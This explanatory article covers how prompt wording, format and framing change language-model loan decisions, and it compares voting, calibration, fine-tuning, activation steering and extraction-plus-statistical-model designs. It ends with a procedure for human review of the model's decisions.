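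Results in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, suggest that a template's effect depends heavily on the question. The thesis measures the gap between the best and worst scores across templates for each question in 11 test datasets, then averages these gaps. It compares that average with the gap between the best and worst templates overall. The two would be equal if one template were always the best and another always the worst. On average over four models, the overall gap was 54% smaller. The best wording for one question may therefore be the worst for another, which limits the gain from searching for a single best prompt.

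### With text access only

The easiest measure is to use one serialisation and one layout for every applicant. The model then receives the same prompt for two applicants with the same record, regardless of who entered the data, and at temperature zero it will nearly always give the same answer.

Fixing the form makes b constant but doesn't remove it. Suppose the chosen template has b = −0.3, and an applicant would have a 55% chance of approval on the facts alone (v = 0.2). With c at zero, her log-odds are −0.1 and her probability of approval is 47.5%, so the model always declines her and every similar applicant. When clerks worded their own prompts, some of these applicants would have got loans, and someone might have noticed the inconsistency. A fixed template produces no such inconsistency to reveal the error, so the officer still has to check its decisions against experienced lenders'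 judgments of past applications.

#### Voting

She can also ask about each applicant using several variants of the prompt and take the majority answer. The table shows the expected results for two invented applicants when five variants are drawn at random from a large pool.

| Share of all variants that lead to approval | Two single prompts disagree | Two votes of five disagree | A vote splits 3–2 |
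|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% | 8% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 58% |

Voting removes almost all the variation for the first applicant but hardly reduces it for the second, where it is most useful as a warning. If the officer refers every 3–2 split to a person, she refers 58% of applicants like the second and only 8% of those like the first. Referring every vote that isn't unanimous would raise those figures to 91% and 41%.

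In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. They used ten tasks, including finding the longest word in a sentence and detecting racial stereotypes, and varied only details such as capitals, separators and the numbering of options. Voting reduced the spread in accuracy in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations, and in nine of them the reduction was at least 44%. The average spread fell from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for both models.

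Voting across variants of a prompt also can't remove a bias that all the variants share. If a model favours the word "no", its answers to five paraphrases of "Should the bank approve this loan?" will all be biased towards rejecting the loan. The variants need to include some where "no" means approval, such as "Should the bank decline this loan?"

#### Telling the model to be objective

Instructing a model to ignore the presentation can make it more sensitive to framing. Hwang and colleagues tested this on framed court cases, medical priorities and moral dilemmas. Framing flipped between 22% and 32% of choices without any countermeasure, depending on the model, and between 51% and 53% when the model was told to evaluate the case objectively. Asking for a rationale before the decision also made flips more common.

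These results look suspiciously bad. With the instruction, vivid wording flipped 49% of Mistral 7B's choices, compared with 9% without it. If the framed answers were unrelated to the original ones, one would expect 50% of choices between two options to flip. The researchers may have made a mistake in reading or pairing the answers. The experiment doesn't show that such instructions generally do harm, but it gives the officer no reason to rely on one.

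### With access to probabilities

If the service returns the probabilities of APPROVE and DECLINE, the officer can average them over N formats f₁ to f_N instead of counting votes. This is a template ensemble:

answer = the y with the highest (1/N) Σ_i p(y | x, f_i)

Averaging the probabilities from different formats uses more information than taking a vote, but one bad format can distort an average more easily. If four formats give APPROVE a probability of 0.55 and a fifth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.45 and the answer is DECLINE, although four of the five formats favoured approval. Seleznyov and colleagues investigated why ensembles sometimes lowered accuracy and found that a single bad format could drag down the average.

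Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probability changes a lot when the input changes slightly:

score(y) = αP(y | x) − (1 − α)s

Here s is the variance of the prediction over several altered inputs, and α is the weight of the penalty. Seleznyov and colleagues replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones and set α to 0.7. The method is poorly suited to the loan example. There are only two answers and their probabilities add up to 1, so a rise in one means an equal fall in the other. Both therefore have the same variance, and the penalty cancels out. Random tokens could also replace the applicant's income, which should change the answer.

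#### Batch calibration

Calibration here means correcting the model's probabilities for bias that the prompt introduces. An early method estimated this bias by replacing the data with "N/A" and asking the model for an answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, both the sentence and the question become "N/A". Because they match, the model favours yes for a reason unrelated to the prompt. The correction cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. An empty loan application isn't neutral either, since a bank that knows nothing about an applicant should decline.

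They instead estimate the lean from a batch of M real cases, which don't need correct labels:

p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ_i p(y | x_i)

corrected answer = the y with the highest p(y | x) − p̄(y)

Suppose the average probability of APPROVE over the bank's batch is 0.70, and the model gives our applicant 0.65. The corrected scores are

APPROVE: 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05

DECLINE: 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05

so the answer changes to DECLINE. With two possible answers, the method simply moves the threshold for approval from 0.5 to the batch average. Dividing by the average instead of subtracting it gives the same threshold.

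This is sensible if half of the applicants in the batch deserve a loan, because an average of 0.70 then shows a bias of 20 points towards approval. But if 70% of them deserve one, an unbiased model would also average 0.70. The method then corrects for a bias that doesn't exist and turns down an applicant who probably deserved the loan.

An officer who knows the proper approval rate r can subtract only the excess, which gives a threshold of 0.5 + (p̄ − r):

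| Proper approval rate | Threshold | Applicant at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | Decline |
| 60% | 0.60 | Approve |
| 70% | 0.50 | Approve |

However, she may not know r for a new batch, and the bank's past approval rate depends on its past mistakes as well as on who applied.

Zhou and colleagues offer another way to adjust the correction when some labelled cases are available. They multiply p̄ by a strength γ, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full one, and choose the value that works best on those cases. In the loan example the threshold becomes 0.5 + 0.2γ, so the correction changes the applicant's result only if γ exceeds 0.75. On their own tasks, this raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%.

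An applicant's result also depends on who else is in the batch. If the average were 0.60 one week and 0.70 the next, the same person would get a loan in the first week but not in the second. Zhou and colleagues suggest a running average, which stabilises as more batches arrive, but the threshold still shifts for early applicants. A bank would do better to estimate the average once, on a fixed set of past applications, and use it until the prompt or the model changes.

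Across 13 language tasks, batch calibration raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L, although PaLM 2-L did worse on three of the tasks. About ten unlabelled examples were enough to estimate the model's lean toward certain answers well. These gains are large, but the method assumes that the classes are fairly even, and they come from tasks where that assumption did little harm.

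#### How the methods compare

The main comparison in *When Punctuation Matters* covers 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each method, the researchers measured the spread in accuracy across ten formats. A method counted as an improvement on a model if its average spread across the tasks was significantly lower than with an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples.

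Batch calibration won on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. Template ensembles won on four but lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on varied formats, which requires access to the weights, gave the highest accuracy but won on only one model, tied on six and lost on one.

The researchers then removed examples until 90% of those left in each task belonged to one class. They scored the methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between predicted and true classes and is zero for a method that always predicts the most common class. The table shows each method's average rank, where 1 is the best of the five.

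| Method | Original classes | 90% in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch calibration performed worse than the ordinary prompt, for the same reason that it wrongly declined our applicant. The same would happen at a bank that should approve nine applicants in ten.

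Batch calibration lowered the spread on the original classes, but this mostly shows that b has shrunk, because changes that cancel out don't affect spread. The applicant-specific part, c, can still change which people get loans.

Seleznyov and colleagues recommend choosing the most probable of the permitted answers instead of letting the model write one, because written answers varied more with format in all eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Hua and colleagues found the opposite for the same model on school science questions when a second model read the written replies. The results probably differ because Seleznyov and colleagues required the written text to match the expected answer exactly. The officer can use either approach if she first checks that her software reads the answers correctly.

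### With access to the weights

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive through training is to fine-tune it on the same examples in many different forms. The comparison above used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the researchers trained on about 50,000 general examples instead of the tasks they were testing, accuracy fell below that of an ordinary prompt, so the high accuracy of fine-tuning came largely from training on the tested tasks. A bank would need its own labelled applications, and the model would learn any prejudice in the labels.

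A second approach adds a consistency loss, which is a penalty for answering two versions of an example differently. Training then tries to minimise

L = CE₁ + CE₂ + β · JS(p₁, p₂)

CE₁ and CE₂ are the usual penalties for giving the correct answer a low probability under each version. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and β is its weight. If the model approves an applicant with probability 0.9 under one version and 0.6 under the other, JS is about 0.06. JS is zero if the probabilities match, even if both versions favour the wrong answer, so the CE terms are needed to keep the model accurate.

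In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, adding the penalty to fine-tuning on varied formats increased the spread and lowered accuracy in every model.

#### Merging the training signals

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* studies this problem in the training process. Each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to move each weight. Different templates for the same example produce different gradients, and ordinary training averages them. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates gave opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradient's size by about a fifth. This is less conflict than chance would produce, since five templates with random directions would conflict on 94% of the weights.

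The thesis proposes a procedure called Prompt-TIES to resolve the conflicts:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each template.
2. Within each gradient, set the smallest 20% of values to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining values to decide whether it should rise or fall.
4. Average only the values that point in that direction, and ignore the others.

If four templates give one weight the values +4, +3, −1 and −2, the ordinary average is +1. Prompt-TIES finds a positive total, drops the two negative values and moves the weight by 3.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, replaces the second step with dropping 20% of the values at random and enlarging the rest to compensate.

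The experiments used four models, trained on 48 datasets with several human-written templates each and tested on the 11 unseen datasets. The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of each question's score across templates. On the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, both merging methods roughly halved this variance compared with other training methods. Qwen also became more accurate than with any other method, while Llama lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters, which were trained with LoRA. The thesis suggests that LoRA's added weights don't line up well enough to be merged one at a time, but it didn't test a remedy.

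The measure leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every template, to avoid rewarding it for failing consistently. But if training causes a model to always get a question wrong that it sometimes answered correctly before, that question drops out and the average variance can improve. A set of six examples in the thesis includes such a case, in which the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same wrong answer under every template. The six were also the least stable examples for another version of the model, so almost any different model would have looked more stable on them.

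The other training methods improved consistency less. Mixing all templates and examples at random raised accuracy more than other ways of arranging the training data in three of the four models, but it didn't reliably reduce the variance. The consistency loss was the best method on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but it did worse than training on a single template for both Qwen models. A contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar, was more dependable, but simple mixing matched or beat it.

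A training run with several templates took six to ten hours, on one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. Merging also stores a gradient for each template, so ten templates need ten times the gradient memory. After training and merging, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model. This is a lot of work for an uncertain gain if a bank has only one prompt to make robust.

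### Judgements and framing

The methods so far mostly address changes in layout and wording, while VALIGN, from Hwang and colleagues, addresses framing. It requires no training, but it changes the model's hidden states while the model processes a case, so it only works with models that users can run themselves.

VALIGN first adds a system prompt that tells the model to step back from the presentation and "let your core values guide your judgment". It then asks the model which values it uses in decisions and extracts a direction w from the hidden state that this question produces. Finally, it compares hidden states for plain and framed versions of the same cases, and finds the four main directions v₁ to v₄ in which vivid wording and an emphasis on the short or long term move them. For each new case, it changes the hidden state h in two steps:

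h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ_k (h* · v_k) v_k

The first step pushes the state towards the model's stated values. The second removes whatever lies along the four framing directions.

VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral 7B. With VALIGN, Mistral and Qwen still flipped about 32% of their choices when the text stressed particular values. Without VALIGN, an ordinary paraphrase flipped about 21% of their choices, so the emphasis on values probably still had an effect of its own.

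The parts of VALIGN also depend on one another. For text that stressed short-term or long-term consequences, framing flipped 30.2% of Llama's choices with no treatment, 13.3% with VALIGN, and 45.6% with VALIGN's second step removed, so an incomplete version can be worse than no treatment. A bank would also object that its decisions should follow its lending policy, not the values a model reports.

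*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a clearer warning about consistency as a goal. Training a model to give more consistent moral verdicts made it more decisive, and indirect answers to people's accounts of their conflicts fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the model still took the narrator's side from both perspectives in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often, up from 5.2% to 7.5%.

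Putting four well-chosen worked examples in the prompt, without any training, made verdicts even less dependent on the order of presentation and reduced how often the model sided with both narrators to 26.8%. But acceptance of the user's framing rose sharply to 29.0%, and the model called 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas irresolvable, up from five. Improving one kind of consistency can thus worsen another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that extended reasoning hardly helped with quarrels, which is another reason not to expect a general solution.

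The framing of a question can also distort a bank's tests for discrimination. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that measured bias differs substantially with framing. If the officer measures the gap between men and women only by asking "Should the bank approve this loan?", she may get a different result than if she asked "Should the bank decline this loan?"

### Leaving the decision to a statistical model

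The language model doesn't have to make the judgement at all. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built a system for children with suspected appendicitis in which a language model only turns a written note into a structured record. It works in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B extracts values such as temperature, white blood cell count and appendix diameter into fixed fields.
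2. Ordinary code checks each value against a plausible range, such as 35 to 42°C for temperature, and marks anything outside it as missing.
3. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees and can handle missing values, estimates the risk of appendicitis.

Rewording the note can change the result only if it changes an extracted value. To test this, the researchers generated notes from the records of two German hospitals, then swapped the first and second halves of each note. They trained XGBoost on 580 children from Regensburg and tested the system on another 202 from Regensburg and 301 from Düsseldorf. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of language models that made the diagnosis directly.

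| System | Regensburg | Regensburg, halves swapped | Düsseldorf | Düsseldorf, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and XGBoost | 85.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 76.4% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 51.5% | 72.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 58.4% | 70.4% | 76.1% |

On the Regensburg notes, the combined system was more accurate and much more consistent. On the original versions of the notes, it missed two of the 86 children with appendicitis, while GPT-5.5 missed 17 and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 36.

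The Düsseldorf results are much weaker than they look. Of the 301 children, 230 had appendicitis, so a program that always diagnosed it would be right 76.4% of the time, which is exactly the system's accuracy on the swapped notes. The system wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 54 of the 71 children without it. Its counts on the unswapped notes are also identical to the published counts for another program, LightGBM, on the original tables. That may be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

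The comparison is also unfair to the language models because only XGBoost had learned from 580 patients at one of the hospitals. One of its fields is the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows at diagnosis and which an operation would probably affect. A model rewrote the swapped notes separately, so swapping the halves changed more than their order. Bateni and Abdolali checked 31 rewritten notes and found errors in about 3.4% of the values. In one case a missing value had become a zero, the same error the loan officer has to prevent when the savings value is missing.

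The design still makes sense for the bank, though the bank has less need for the language model. The loan record is already a table, so a conventional credit model can use it directly, and no wording can affect the result. Azime and colleagues found that few language models beat even a simple regression on such records. The bank might use a language model to extract facts from an applicant's letter and apply the same kind of range check. But that check catches only implausible values and would miss an income extracted as 9,200 instead of 2,900, so a person should confirm any extracted value that could change the decision.

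### A procedure for the loan officer

If the bank still wants a language model's opinion on each application, the officer can combine the cheaper methods.

She should first keep constant everything that has no reason to vary, including the model version, the temperature, the lending policy, the order of the fields, the currency and the wording for missing values. A template should produce the record, and ordinary code should calculate repayments as a share of income. She should leave out sex and any other field that the bank is not allowed to use.

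She then varies the question in two ways that each push the answer in a known direction. One pair of prompts asks whether the bank should approve the loan, and the other asks whether it should decline the loan. Each pair presents the options in both orders. The table shows the decisions of three invented models.

| Question | Order of options | Consistently favours approval | Always answers YES | Always picks the first option |
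|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the bank approve? | YES, NO | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Should the bank approve? | NO, YES | Approve | Approve | Decline |
| Should the bank decline? | YES, NO | Approve | Decline | Decline |
| Should the bank decline? | NO, YES | Approve | Decline | Approve |

Both faulty models produce a tie. Models with weaker leans will produce ties or 3–1 splits for borderline applicants, so the officer accepts a model's answer only when all four decisions agree.

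Before using the procedure, she runs it on the 200 past applications, which takes 800 runs, to see how many cases split and how often the unanimous decisions are right. The conventional credit model should be tested on the same unanimous cases, because the split ones are probably harder and excluding them only for the language model would give it an unfair advantage. If the credit model does as well, the bank doesn't need the language model's decisions.

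For each application, the bank should log the four complete prompts, the model version and settings, the raw replies, the decisions the software read from them, and the name of anyone who changed the outcome. A sudden rise in the share of splits may mean the provider has updated the model or a field has changed format. The officer should repeat the 200 test cases after any change to the model or the template.

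A person should decide every split case, every case with an unreadable reply and every case in which the policy depends on a missing value. None of these should become a refusal by default. Because all four prompts can produce the same wrong answer, a person should also review a random sample of unanimous cases, perhaps one in twenty, without seeing the model's answer first. If reviewers reject unanimous decisions about as often as they reject the majority answer in split cases, agreement between the prompts is no guide to which answers to trust, and the bank should stop using it to decide who gets a human review.
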